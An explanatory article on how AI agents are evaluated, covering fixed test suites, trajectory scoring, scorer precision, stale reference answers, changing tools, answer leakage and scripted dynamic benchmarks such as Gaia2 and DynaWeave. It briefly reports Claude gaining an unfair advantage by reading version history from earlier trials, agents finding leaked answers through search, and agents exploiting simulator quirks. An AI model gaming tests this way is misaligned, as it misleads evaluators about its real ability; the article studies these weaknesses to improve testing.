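# Evaluating AI agents on changing tasks: fixed test suites, trajectory scoring and the biases of LLM judges

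## What an agent test consists of

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools or operating software. For example, an agent with access to the office calendar can find a free meeting room and book it, while a chatbot asked about booking one replies with text. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, widely used kinds include agents that write software, do research, operate a computer through its screen and talk to customers.

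Testing a language model on single answers requires only a prompt, a response and a rule for grading the response. An agent changes things as it works, so testing one also requires software for it to work in, a record of what it did, and a way to decide whether the result is right. Researchers usually publish these pieces together as a benchmark. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses "agent benchmark" loosely to mean a public evaluation that gives a language model multi-step tasks from a fixed set and scores each attempt with a runnable grader. Its examples include SWE-bench, where agents repair reported faults in real software projects, WebArena, where they use working websites, and OSWorld, where they operate a desktop computer.

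Most agent benchmarks are static, as Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta observed in *Gaia2* (2026). A static test suite has a fixed list of tasks, a fixed starting state for each and fixed success criteria, and its environment changes only when the agent acts. (A change during a run that the agent did not cause is an exogenous event; a static suite has none.)

For example, an office assistant receives a request to book a meeting room for half an hour at 15:30 today. The office has two rooms. When the run starts, the calendar shows a meeting in the large room from 15:00 to 16:00 and nothing in the small one. The tester compares the run with the correct result, called the reference, which here is a calendar entry for the small room at 15:30.

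Real tests contain similar tasks. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates a workplace with five databases (calendar, email, website traffic, customer records and project tasks) and gives agents 26 tools for using them. One request reads "Book a 30-minute meeting with Sam for tomorrow at 9:30". The calendar holds 300 events, each with an identifier, a name, a participant's email address, a start time and a duration. The team wrote 69 task templates by hand and used a program to generate ten tasks from each, for a total of 690. Each template has a function that computes what the databases should contain after a correct run, so nobody had to write the reference for each task by hand.

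### The task, the starting state and the environment

In the simplest notation, used in *ClawGym II* (2026), a task is a pair (u, W₀), where u is the user's instruction and W₀ is the initial workspace, including files, documents and running services. This is enough to start a run but not to score it, so *STAGE-Claw* (2026) adds a target for the final state, a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria) and an executable verifier (code that decides whether the run succeeded). A run succeeds if its final state is in a set of acceptable states. In the meeting-room task that set is narrow because only one room is free. If both rooms were free, a sensible tester would accept either. The definition in *STAGE-Claw* also requires the agent to preserve existing data that matters, so an assistant that deleted the other team's meeting and took the large room would fail.

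The environment is the software and data that the agent reads and changes. Froger and colleagues simulate a phone with twelve apps, including email, contacts and a calendar, and 101 tools. Each app keeps its own data and has read tools, which only retrieve data, such as a search through emails, and write tools, which change it, such as one that sends an email. The distinction matters for scoring because only write actions can bring about or spoil the end state.

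Some environments also include a simulated user, played by a language model. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, treats this user as part of the environment. The user can answer questions and supply details, but only the agent can directly call the tools that change the data.

Styles and colleagues used a simulation instead of real services such as Gmail, because those require authentication and their contents change over time. A simulation can start from the same state every time. The one that Froger and colleagues built is deterministic given a fixed starting state and a fixed seed (the number that determines all random choices), so the same actions at the same moments produce the same results.

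Testers restore the starting state before each attempt so that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Without a reset, the second attempt at booking a meeting room would begin with the first attempt's booking already in the calendar. Each trial in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on customer-management software, begins by loading one task and resetting the software to the state the task specifies. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

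### The agent is a model and a harness

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, turns that text into tool calls, runs the tools, returns the results to the model and decides when to stop. A test therefore always measures the model and the harness together.

The harness can have a sizeable effect on an agent's score. Styles and colleagues required the model to write the keyword ACTION before each tool call. Their GPT-4 agent's most frequent error was breaking this format, which meant it took no action. When they changed the harness to repeat the task up to five times if the keyword was missing, accuracy rose from 43% to 49% with the same model on the same tasks. These figures are from 2024, and current models rarely make this mistake, but scores still depend on the harness as well as the model.

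Recent leaderboards score combinations of a model and its setup. The leaderboard in *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of 420 office tasks, has 124 rows. Each row combines one of 14 models, one of five harnesses and one of two ways of presenting the tools, either as a complete list or through a search function. When reports omit these details, readers can't tell whether scores are comparable. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The two reports had used different harnesses, and an afternoon of reading did not settle which score to cite. In their view, a score belongs to the whole combination of model, harness, environment image (the packaged copy of the software), stopping rule and grader.

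The stopping rule is easy to overlook, but it can affect an agent's score. Froger and colleagues end a run after 200 steps, or earlier if the record no longer fits in the model's context window, time runs out, or the verifier reaches a verdict. A slow but accurate agent could score lower with a limit of 50 steps than with 200.

### The trajectory

The full record of one run is its trajectory. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, a study of how to score agents that use websites, write it as

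o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ₋₁, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ

where each o is an observation, each r is the reasoning that the model writes before acting, and each a is an action. For a web agent, an observation consists of a screenshot and a text description of the page's structure. For an agent that works through tools, it is usually the text that the last tool returned.

In the meeting-room run, o₁ is the request. The model reasons that it needs a room that is free at 15:30 (r₁) and searches the calendar (a₁). The search result, o₂, lists the small room. The model chooses it (r₂) and creates an entry (a₂). The run ends with o₃, a confirmation containing the entry's details, so n = 3.

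The alternation of reasoning and action goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose format many harnesses still use. As the paper describes it, the model chooses each action based on its context, which is the history of the run so far. A written thought is added to that context and can influence later actions, but it doesn't change the environment. For example, the calendar stays empty until the assistant calls the tool, even if it has already reasoned at length about the small room.

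Actions are different, and Lù and colleagues express the difference in one equation:

oᵢ₊₁ = B(oᵢ, aᵢ)

Here B is the browser, which takes the current page and the agent's action and produces the next page. This is a simplification, because the next page also depends on data that was not on the screen. *CRM-Agent-Bench* and *One Success Isn't Reliability* separate what the agent sees from the underlying state by describing a task as a partially observable Markov decision process. In this standard model of sequential choice, each action moves the environment from one state to the next, and the agent sees only part of the state. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the agent receives the conversation, the tool results and the tool descriptions, but not the raw database, the simulated user's private instructions or the scoring criteria.

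In both formulations, the agent's actions help determine what it has to deal with next, whereas a wrong answer on an ordinary exam doesn't change the later questions. If a₂ had mistakenly put the booking at 14:30, the confirmation would show 14:30, later searches would return a calendar containing the wrong entry, and the assistant would have to notice and remove that entry before it could reach the reference.

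Some tests of web agents keep the exam format. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (2026) that in the original Mind2Web, the agent predicts the next action on recorded pages and its prediction changes nothing. Such tests are cheap to run at scale, but because a wrong action has no consequences, they cannot show one mistake leading to another or an agent recovering from a mistake. Styles and colleagues describe a recovery in which an agent tried to create a task on a board named "Front End". This error triggered a reply from the tool that no such board existed but that "Front end" did, and the agent's second attempt succeeded.

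### The scorer and the reported score

A scorer turns a finished run into a verdict or a number. It can examine the end result, the steps the agent took, or both. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message says that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Three kinds of scorer are common. One is the end-state verifier, a program that checks for the required result, here an entry for the small room at 15:30. The verifier of Styles and colleagues compares all five databases with their expected contents, regardless of the steps the agent took.

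A step score rates the trajectory itself. It may compare the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence, such as searching the calendar and then creating the entry. Yehudai and colleagues list versions of this comparison that require an exact match, accept a partial match, or ignore the order of the calls.

An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the task and some or all of the trajectory, then returns a verdict. The testers design its prompt and often give it a rubric. It can assess results that are hard to check with code, such as the tone of a message.

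In practice, tests combine these kinds. Froger and colleagues check every write action against a reference, comparing items such as identifiers exactly and using a language model for free text. Human reviewers can score runs too, but they are slow and expensive, so they mainly check the automatic scorers.

The reported score is usually the share of tasks that the agent passed. A task may involve several checks, and testers must decide how to combine them. A run in *CRM-Agent-Bench* has to pass all of them, while other tests add up weighted points. Testers can also report more than one figure from the same runs. Styles and colleagues reported accuracy alongside "side effects", the share of tasks in which the agent changed the databases in a way that did not match the reference. On the 110 calendar tasks, their GPT-4 agent had 65% accuracy and 22% side effects, so in the remaining 13% it failed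 without side effects, which is a less serious failure for the calendar's owner.

The number of runs also matters, because a model's output varies between attempts. Froger and colleagues ran each scenario three times, while each row of results in *OfficePrism* comes from a single run through the 420 tasks.

### Precision, recall and the false positive rate

A scorer can be wrong, and one overall score does not show how often or in which direction. To find out, researchers compare the scorer's verdicts with human labels on a sample of runs. The table shows invented results for 100 runs of the meeting-room assistant.

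| | Really succeeded | Really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer marked "success" | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Scorer marked "failure" | 4 | 51 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Precision, the share of runs marked successful that succeeded, is 36 of 45, or 80%. Recall, the share of successful runs that the scorer marked successful, is 36 of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate, the share of failed runs that the scorer marked successful, is 9 of 60, or 15%. The test would report a success rate of 45%, although the true rate is 40%.

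People easily confuse precision with the false positive rate because both depend on the nine wrongly accepted runs. Precision is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, while the false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the scorer accepted. Suppose the same scorer judges 100 runs of a weaker assistant that really succeeds only 20 times. If recall stays at 90% and the false positive rate at 15%, the scorer accepts 18 of the 20 good runs and 12 of the 80 bad ones. Precision falls from 80% to 60% although the scorer has not changed. A precision figure therefore describes a scorer on a particular batch of runs, and it may not carry over to an agent that succeeds more or less often.

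The choice of which measure to weight most depends on how the scores will be used. Lù and colleagues put precision first, partly because developers use scorers to select successful runs as training material, and every wrongly accepted run then becomes an example of how to do the task badly. Low recall makes them discard good examples, which does less harm. Froger and colleagues reported a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95 for their verifier on 450 hand-labelled trajectories.

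The columns headed "really" also depend on human judgement. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 trajectories and had a second annotator label one batch again. In 89.3% of cases in that batch, the two annotators agreed on whether the agent had succeeded.

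## Why a fixed test suite misjudges agents in a changing environment

Suppose the meeting-room assistant passes its test and starts work in a real office. A colleague books the small room between the assistant's search and its booking. A month later, an update to the calendar software rewords the instructions for the booking tool. Someone also posts the test's tasks and answers online, where the next assistant can find them. The score may have been accurate for the test's frozen calendar, but it is now a poor guide to how an assistant will do at work.

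These changes distort scores in different ways. A frozen test doesn't measure how an agent adapts to change during a run. When the environment changes between runs, reference answers go out of date, so scores from different months are no longer comparable. Once a test is published, its questions can leak, and scores can then rise with no gain in ability. Each problem needs its own remedy, so replacing leaked questions with fresh ones, for instance, doesn't test adaptation. *DynaWeave* (2026) makes part of this distinction by separating benchmarks whose environment changes while the agent works, such as Gaia2, from those whose tools and data change between versions of the environment.

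### Change during a run

In a static suite, only the agent changes anything, so an assistant that searches the calendar once and books a room straight away scores as well as one that checks again just before booking. The second assistant may even score slightly worse, because the extra search counts towards the step limit. Yet only the second would notice if a colleague had taken the room after the first search.

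To measure the difference, testers need the same task with and without the change. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides such pairs for agents that find places and plan trips in a simulation of six real cities. Both versions of a task start from the same state and use the same request. In one example, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group dinner, with vegetarian options, a table at the right time and a journey of at most 20 minutes for everyone. In the static version, Restaurant A meets these conditions throughout. In the dynamic version, Restaurant A becomes unavailable during the run and Restaurant B extends its opening hours, so B becomes the correct answer. The agent can discover these scripted events with its tools, but its actions don't alter them.

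Across nine models, performance was 70.3% lower than on the matching static tasks in one form of the dynamic setting and 79.3% lower in another. These drops are relative, so a 70.3% drop would take a success rate of 30% to about 9%. The static tasks were already hard, and on those such as identifying a place from clues, the best agent succeeded on only 38.0% of first attempts.

Zhou and colleagues trace much of the loss to agents that failed to fetch new information after a change. The size of the drop also reflects the task design, because the team wrote events that make the original answer wrong, so an agent that never checks again is bound to fail. The same agent would fail far less often in an office where colleagues seldom take a room at the last minute. To predict failures in a particular workplace, a tester therefore also needs to know how often relevant changes happen there.

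*STT-Arena* (2026), another test that introduces changes during the run, describes how agents fail. Many kept to the plan they had made before the change and called the same tools with similar inputs. One repeatedly retried a route that was now blocked. Another noticed that something had changed but mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault, so it tried to fix the wrong problem. Others responded sensibly but didn't check the result. For example, one agent reallocated resources without noticing that they still fell short of demand.

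### Stale answers

Change between runs is most obvious in tests that use live websites. A tester who records a hotel's price in March can't safely use it to grade an answer in May.

In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such answers expire. Their 77 tasks include comparing products and planning trips. A language model checks the agent's claims against the web pages it cites, as they stand at the time of scoring, rather than against stored answers. The team scored one saved set of runs, covering all 77 tasks, three times. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. The agents' outputs had not changed, but prices, review counts and availability on the web can change. Scoring noise is unlikely to explain the drop, because five repeated scorings of another saved set differed by less than one percentage point.

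When a benchmark stores its reference answers, an agent can report today's figure correctly and still be marked wrong because the stored answer is out of date. *WebFovea* (2026), a study of agents that operate live websites by sight, reports the causes of failure on 100 public tasks. In 13 of them, the reference no longer matched the website or used a different definition of the quantity (such as global warming potential over 100 years versus 20). Another 16 tasks used websites that the team could not reach from its network. Depending on how far these two groups overlap, a faultless agent would have scored roughly 71% to 84%.

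Testers can drop or rewrite expired tasks, but different teams then end up with different tests. This happened with WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), WebVoyager's creators have not actively maintained it, and other developers have made their own repairs. Browser Use excluded 55 tasks as "impossible", although many were merely difficult. Skyvern made some tasks easier, for example by changing a request for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe to one for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars.

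Such repairs can change an agent's score more than switching to a new model. Suppose an agent completes 500 of the 643 tasks, a score of 77.8%. If all 55 excluded tasks are among its failures, it scores 85.0% on the remaining 588 without having improved. *RMSWeb* (2026), which trains web agents, uses a 588-task set based on Browser Use's selection and moves expired travel dates into the future. It ran all its models within the same period because absolute scores can drift as websites change. Testing in the same period makes the models in one study comparable with each other, but not with those in a study from the previous year.

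Running agents again for each comparison and scoring them promptly seems to keep comparisons stable over short periods. Huang and colleagues ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and scored each run immediately. They found no systematic decline, and the agents' ranking stayed the same. On individual tasks, 87.4% of the pairwise orderings stayed the same.

Better record-keeping would help over longer periods. *WebFovea* recommends storing each reference answer with a dated screenshot of the evidence. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that collect and organise information, has a policy of logging any change to a task or scorer as a new version and archiving the old one. Readers can then tell which test produced a score, though a score from an old version doesn't show how the agent would do today.

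### Changing tools

An agent's tools can change even when the data stay the same. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs, or parameters. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how these servers change and how the changes affect agents.

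They first checked 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in week 1 to 52.0% in week 12. The main causes were rejected requests and internal server errors, which the team attributes to compatibility conflicts as the software evolved. They also collected the release histories of 515 servers, covering 9,273 versions. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%. Servers also tended to gain more tools, more parameters and longer descriptions.

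Old versions often no longer run, so the team simulated change. They derived 11 kinds of change from the release histories. Four concern whole tools, such as adding or removing one. Four concern parameters, such as adding an optional one or tightening the rules for a parameter's values. The other three only reword descriptions. In each round, Claude Opus 4.5 chose one change and edited the server's source code, aiming to keep its original functions intact. A second model then tested the result.

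Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks, using tools from 123 servers in their original form, after three rounds of changes and after five. An LLM judge scored each run from 1 to 10 on how well it fulfilled the task. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Original tools | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
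| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

Newer models have since replaced those at the top. With the original tools, the three best models were within 0.08 points of each other. After five rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 led by more than half a point. A test on the original tools alone could not have shown this gap. The weakest models' scores barely changed, probably because they were already failing most of the tasks.

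Nine of the 11 kinds of change lowered scores. Adding a tool lowered them most (−0.96 points), followed by adding a tool while rewording related ones (−0.90) and rewording a tool's description (−0.81). Removing a tool lowered scores only slightly (−0.13), while replacing a tool (+0.10) and removing unnecessary parameters (+0.08) raised them slightly. These estimates are rough because, when a server had undergone several changes, Liu and colleagues divided the effect on the score equally among them.

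One example shows how a harmless-looking edit to a tool's description can make an agent perform worse. A user wants morning train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepts either a city name or a station code, and the agent searched for all trains between the two cities and received a perfect score. The new description adds that another tool can supply the station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched only for trains between two specific stations, missed the rest and scored 5. It had called the tools correctly but followed a worse plan. This was typical of the three strongest models. Their planning and reasoning errors each rose by about a third, but invalid calls and poor choices of tool did not increase significantly.

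The experiment didn't quite measure whether agents adapt to change. Each run starts with the current tool descriptions, and the standard agent has no memory of earlier versions, so it has nothing to unlearn. Part of the drop may come from how the team selected the tasks. They wrote them for the original tools and kept only those that scored at least 9 out of 10 for solvability with those tools, so almost any change could make the tools fit the tasks less well.

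A check with real software fits this explanation. The team ran 86 of the tasks on 50 historical versions of the servers. Compared with the current versions, scores were 12.3% lower for GPT-5.4, 11.7% lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.1% lower for Claude Opus 4.6. The team takes this as confirmation that the problem seen in simulation is real. But these servers were older than the ones the tasks were written for, and so probably simpler. Scores seem to fall whichever way the tools differ from the version used to write the test, and whatever the cause, a score from one version overstated performance on another.

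Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, found almost the opposite pattern of harm. They added capabilities to a simulated online shop, then added shortcuts between existing functions, and finally removed some tools. With the added capabilities, three of five models completed more of their tasks than in the original shop, and the other two lost at most two percentage points. After the removals, four of the five did 7 to 22 points worse than in the original shop. GPT-5 went from an average of 8.1 tool calls per task to 20.6, partly because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked.

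The two studies probably disagree because they use similar terms for different changes. When Liu and colleagues remove a tool, they move its essential function into another tool. Li and colleagues may cut off access to a function, although they keep other routes open where a task needs them. Liu and colleagues also keep the same tasks throughout, so a new tool is mostly a distraction, while Li and colleagues write new tasks for each version that can involve the new tools. A difference in Li and colleagues' scores may therefore come from the tasks as well as the tools.

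Li and colleagues also tested agents that remembered an earlier version, giving them either a full record of previous interactions or a summary. Most then made fewer tool calls, but their success rates stayed flat or fell, which suggests that some of what they remembered was out of date. A static suite would have shown the drop in calls but hidden much of the risk of relying on outdated information.

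### Published tasks and answers

An agent with web search can find a test's questions and answers online while taking it. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks in six sets of medical questions. They distinguished between search results that point to a benchmark or a known source of exam questions, pages that contain the question, and pages that also contain its answer.

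Only the last of these helped consistently. In MedMCQA, an older and widely copied set of exam questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research came across the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its current answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found the leaked one and 79% of the time one step later. (The first figure is low partly because the team counted steps with no answer yet as wrong.)

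The effect on overall scores was much smaller. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4 percentage points, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. That matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those with no sign of a leak (20.8%). The estimate may be too high, because it assumes that the questions with and without signs of a leak were equally hard. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two percentage points to its score.

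A high rate of leakage doesn't necessarily inflate scores much either. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical set. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could answer most of the questions without those pages. On harder questions, the same rate of leakage could inflate scores far more. The team recommends that testers restrict agents to a closed collection of sources, keep some test sets private and publish full search records.

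Tests of agents that operate software have a related weakness, because a script can complete tasks by repeating actions that worked once. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta, 2026) demonstrated this with a script of about one megabyte that replayed the clicks and keystrokes from a frontier model's successful runs without reading the screen. On OSWorld, the script succeeded on 71.1% of tasks and the model on 70.6%. On MobileWorld, a set of smartphone tasks, the script scored 41.5% and the model 32.7%.

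A short calculation explains how a blind script can beat the model it copies. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of success on task i. The team runs the model k times on each task and stores one successful run, if there is one. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

and in a deterministic environment that always starts from the same state, the stored actions will then work every time. The script's expected score is the average of this expression over all tasks. This is the same as the model's pass@k, the share of tasks it is expected to solve at least once in k attempts. If the model has a 50% chance on every task, a script built from three attempts should score 87.5%. With enough attempts, the script's score approaches 100%, provided that the model has some chance of success on every task.

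The experiment shows that an agent could do well on these benchmarks by repeating memorised actions. It does not show that any commercial model does this, but a benchmark score can't rule it out, particularly if the model's training data included recordings of successful runs.

Varying the starting state largely removes the weakness. D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld, a set of 15 simulated mobile apps whose stored data, visual theme and opening screen vary from run to run. The script scored 6.9% on DigiWorld, and the model scored 45.7%. But these variations are all set before the run begins, so DigiWorld tests whether an agent looks at the screen but not whether it notices a change halfway through.

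### When a fixed test is enough

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls for better tests of systems that act over time, but it also defends fixed tests, in which a model receives a set input and a scorer grades its final answer. Researchers can give every model the same items, repeat the test and combine the results easily, all at low cost. Interactive tests may require long runs, software that can return to an earlier state, simulated users and repeated attempts. If interactive tests became the default, large laboratories could afford them more easily than small research groups.

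For Xuan and colleagues, the choice depends on what the score is supposed to show. They describe an evaluation as a function

E: X → Y

where X is the evidence that the scorer accepts and Y is the resulting judgement, such as a pass or a ranking. If the input and the final answer contain all the evidence needed, a fixed test is cheaper, cleaner and easier to reproduce. Interaction becomes necessary when a system's earlier actions affect what it encounters later and this matters for the judgement. A conversation of many turns doesn't qualify if the tester wrote all the prompts in advance, whereas a short task with one tool call may qualify if the result changes what the system sees or can do next.

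By this definition, most static agent suites are already interactive, because the assistant's booking changes the calendar it will see later. Exogenous change, which the assistant doesn't cause, is an additional condition, but the same reasoning applies to it. A test in which only the assistant changes the calendar can support the claim that it turns requests into correct entries, but not that it copes in a busy office, where colleagues change the calendar too.

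Xuan and colleagues think people sometimes exaggerate the cost of interactive testing. Many tests already produce tool calls, logs and edited files but discard them after checking the final answer. Scoring that material could reveal, for example, whether an agent recovered from an error, without another run. They also acknowledge that interactive tests have weaknesses. An agent can learn to exploit the quirks of a simulator or the habits of a predictable simulated user, and small differences in timing or starting state can change how a run unfolds.

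Testing on the live web is also difficult. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, points out that important changes to websites usually take a long time, so measuring their effect would require repeating experiments over that period. The correct answers may change in the meantime, and anti-bot checks can stop the agent altogether. A tester who wants to study adaptation therefore has good reason to keep the controlled environment and add changes deliberately.

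A fixed suite may be mostly adequate for ranking models. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, five rounds of changes to the tools moved Claude Opus 4.6 from third place to first and Gemma 4 31B from ninth to sixth, but the other ten models stayed in the same relative order. The original test separated strong models from weak ones fairly well, but it gave nine of the twelve a higher score than they got with the changed tools. It also ranked Claude Opus 4.6, which coped best with the changes, behind two models that coped much worse.

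## Building tests whose environment changes on schedule

A tester can let the environment change during a run and keep the test repeatable by scripting the changes in advance. The task specifies what will change, what triggers the change and whether the agent receives a message about it. Every agent faces the same script, but a change may come after a fast agent has finished and while a slow one is still working.

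### A simulated phone with a running clock

Froger and colleagues published Gaia2 in February 2026. It runs on Agents Research Environments (ARE), a platform they built for such tests. Each simulated phone belongs to an invented person, and a language model wrote most of its contents, such as the emails, chats and calendar entries. A phone holds 400,000 to 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of data, not counting files, so the agent has to search for what it needs.

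ARE's clock keeps running while the model thinks, unlike in most agent tests. If a model takes 40 seconds to choose its next action, 40 seconds pass on the phone, and any email due in that period arrives first. An agent with nothing to do until someone replies can call a wait tool, which skips the simulation to the next event, so a scenario that spans hours can run in minutes.

A scenario's events form a directed acyclic graph, a set of events joined by arrows that never form a loop. An event can happen only after every event with an arrow leading to it. It can also have a set time, either on the clock or relative to another event. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from his mother and forward it to his father as soon as it arrives. The agent asks for the password in a chat, but the mother sends it by email. The graph places her email after the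 agent's request, so the email can't arrive first.

ARE has three preset notification levels. At the lowest, the agent receives only messages from its user. The middle level, which Gaia2 uses by default, adds alerts about events such as new emails, cancelled rides and calendar changes by other people. The highest adds alerts about background changes, such as new products in a shop. The agent can always check for changes itself, so the same event can test whether it reacts to an alert or, if there is no alert, whether it checks on its own.

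A scripted scenario stops making sense if the agent doesn't do what the author expected. For example, a friend can't reply to an invitation that the agent never sent. ARE can therefore run the verifier each time the agent reports back to the user, and continue the scenario only if everything so far is correct. This keeps the scenario coherent but makes the scores harder to interpret. An agent that makes an early mistake fails before anything has changed, so a low score for adaptability may partly reflect ordinary errors.

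### Gaia2's scores, old and new

Human annotators wrote 800 scenarios, 160 for each of five capabilities. The team then made two altered copies of 160 of them, bringing the total to 1,120. One copy adds random tool errors and irrelevant events (Noise), and the other replaces the apps with other agents that the main agent must message (Agent2Agent). The scenarios require no specialist knowledge, and according to Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), people should in principle be able to solve them all.

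The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. "High" refers to the amount of reasoning that GPT-5 does before it answers.

| Capability | What the agent has to do | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order | 69.2 | 62.1 | 79.4 |
| Search | Combine facts from several apps | 79.6 | 60.6 | 96.2 |
| Ambiguity | Report an impossible or unclear request | 51.9 | 27.3 | 46.9 |
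| Adaptability | Revise its work after a reply or cancellation | 40.4 | 42.1 | 55.0 |
| Time | Act at the right moment | 0.0 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| *Mean of these five* | | 48.2 | 40.1 | 56.4 |
| Noise | Cope with errors and distractions | 35.4 | 31.2 | – |
| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents | 17.9 | 32.5 | – |
| *Mean of all seven* | | 42.1 | 37.8 | – |

The 42% for GPT-5 (high) is more than a year old. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* dates it to 9 September 2025, and the newest entry there is from three weeks later. The GPT-5.5 scores come from *DynaWeave*, which covers only the first five capabilities. On those five, GPT-5.5 scores 56.4% and GPT-5 (high) scores 48.2%. Most of the improvement is in Search and Adaptability.

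A much higher recent score comes from easier conditions. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, report an average of 82.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the first four capabilities. They leave out Time, the hardest group, and count a scenario as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. They also use a different harness, OpenClaw, so the higher score may not be due to the model alone.

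One Time scenario asks the agent to message some colleagues about who will order a cab, and to order it itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The verifier accepts an action from 5 seconds before the due time to 25 seconds after it. To measure how much of the difficulty came from slowness, Froger and colleagues reran the Time scenarios with the model's thinking taking no simulated time. Scores rose from 0.0% to 34.4% for GPT-5 (high) and from 8.1% to 26.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking. GPT-5 could therefore handle some deadlines when speed didn't matter, but it still failed about two thirds of the scenarios.

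More reasoning helped GPT-5 with some tasks and hurt it with others. As its reasoning effort went from minimal to low to high, its Execution score rose from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, while its Time score fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to 0.0%. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real-time interactive problems, found a similar but much smaller effect in a newer model, Claude Opus 5, which averaged 15.3% with low effort and 12.7% with high effort over three runs.

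The Adaptability scenarios are more predictable than office work, where a colleague might take a meeting room without warning. Every change the agent must adapt to follows from something it did earlier, such as a friend's reply to its message. The user also tells the agent in advance what it may do if a change occurs. In one scenario, a user is meeting a friend to view a property and asks the agent to update the booking if the friend suggests another property or time.

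### Turning static tasks into dynamic ones

Writing such scenarios by hand is slow. *DynaWeave*, published in October 2026, describes a way to generate them from existing static tasks. The method starts with a task's working environment, its starting state, the user's instruction and the original verifier. It has five steps.

1. **Propose events.** A language model suggests plausible changes to the user's request, to the environment or to outside information (a typhoon warning at a traveller's destination, for example). It turns each into a specific event with a cause and effects. Program checks and a separate review remove events that can't run, seem implausible or make no difference to the task. The model then arranges compatible events in a graph like the ones in ARE.
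2. **Set the triggers.** An event can follow a particular action by the agent, occur at a set time on a virtual clock, or occur by chance with a given probability at each step. A fixed random seed makes the chance events repeatable.
3. **Decide what the agent learns.** A "loud" event comes with a notification. A "silent" one doesn't, so the agent has to discover it with its tools. A "partial" one reveals only some of the change.
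4. **Revise the affected checks.** A language model identifies which of the original checks the event would make wrong and rewrites only those. The revision applies only if the event actually occurs during the run.
5. **Test the new verifier.** With the events switched off, it must agree with the original. With them on, it must reject a solution to the old task that the event should have invalidated, and accept an adapted one.

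The virtual clock starts at c₀ = 0 and advances after each tool call:

cₖ₊₁ = cₖ + d(aₖ)

Here d(aₖ) is the simulated duration of action aₖ, which is the same for every agent. An event scheduled for time cₑ occurs after the first action that brings the clock to cₑ or later, if its other conditions hold. Thinking takes no time on this clock, so the event occurs at the same point for any two agents that make the same calls, however fast their models are. This makes comparisons cleaner than in ARE, but the test can't detect that an agent is too slow.

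The team produced 2,095 scenarios with 3,414 events across 36 environments and used them to train small models. The results are better evidence that the scenarios are useful for training than that they test adaptation well. After training, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters completed 90.8% of tasks on CostBench, up from 72.4%. CostBench is a planning benchmark in which the cost and availability of tools can change. On Gaia2, the same model's average rose only from 3.3% to 5.0%, and none of the three trained models exceeded 2.1% on Adaptability or 1.0% on Time.

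### The meeting room with two changes

The meeting-room task can go through the same steps. Suppose the original verifier checks that the new booking starts at 15:30, lasts half an hour, is in a room that is free at that time, and leaves the existing entries unchanged. Only the small room will do, because the large one is booked from 15:00 to 16:00.

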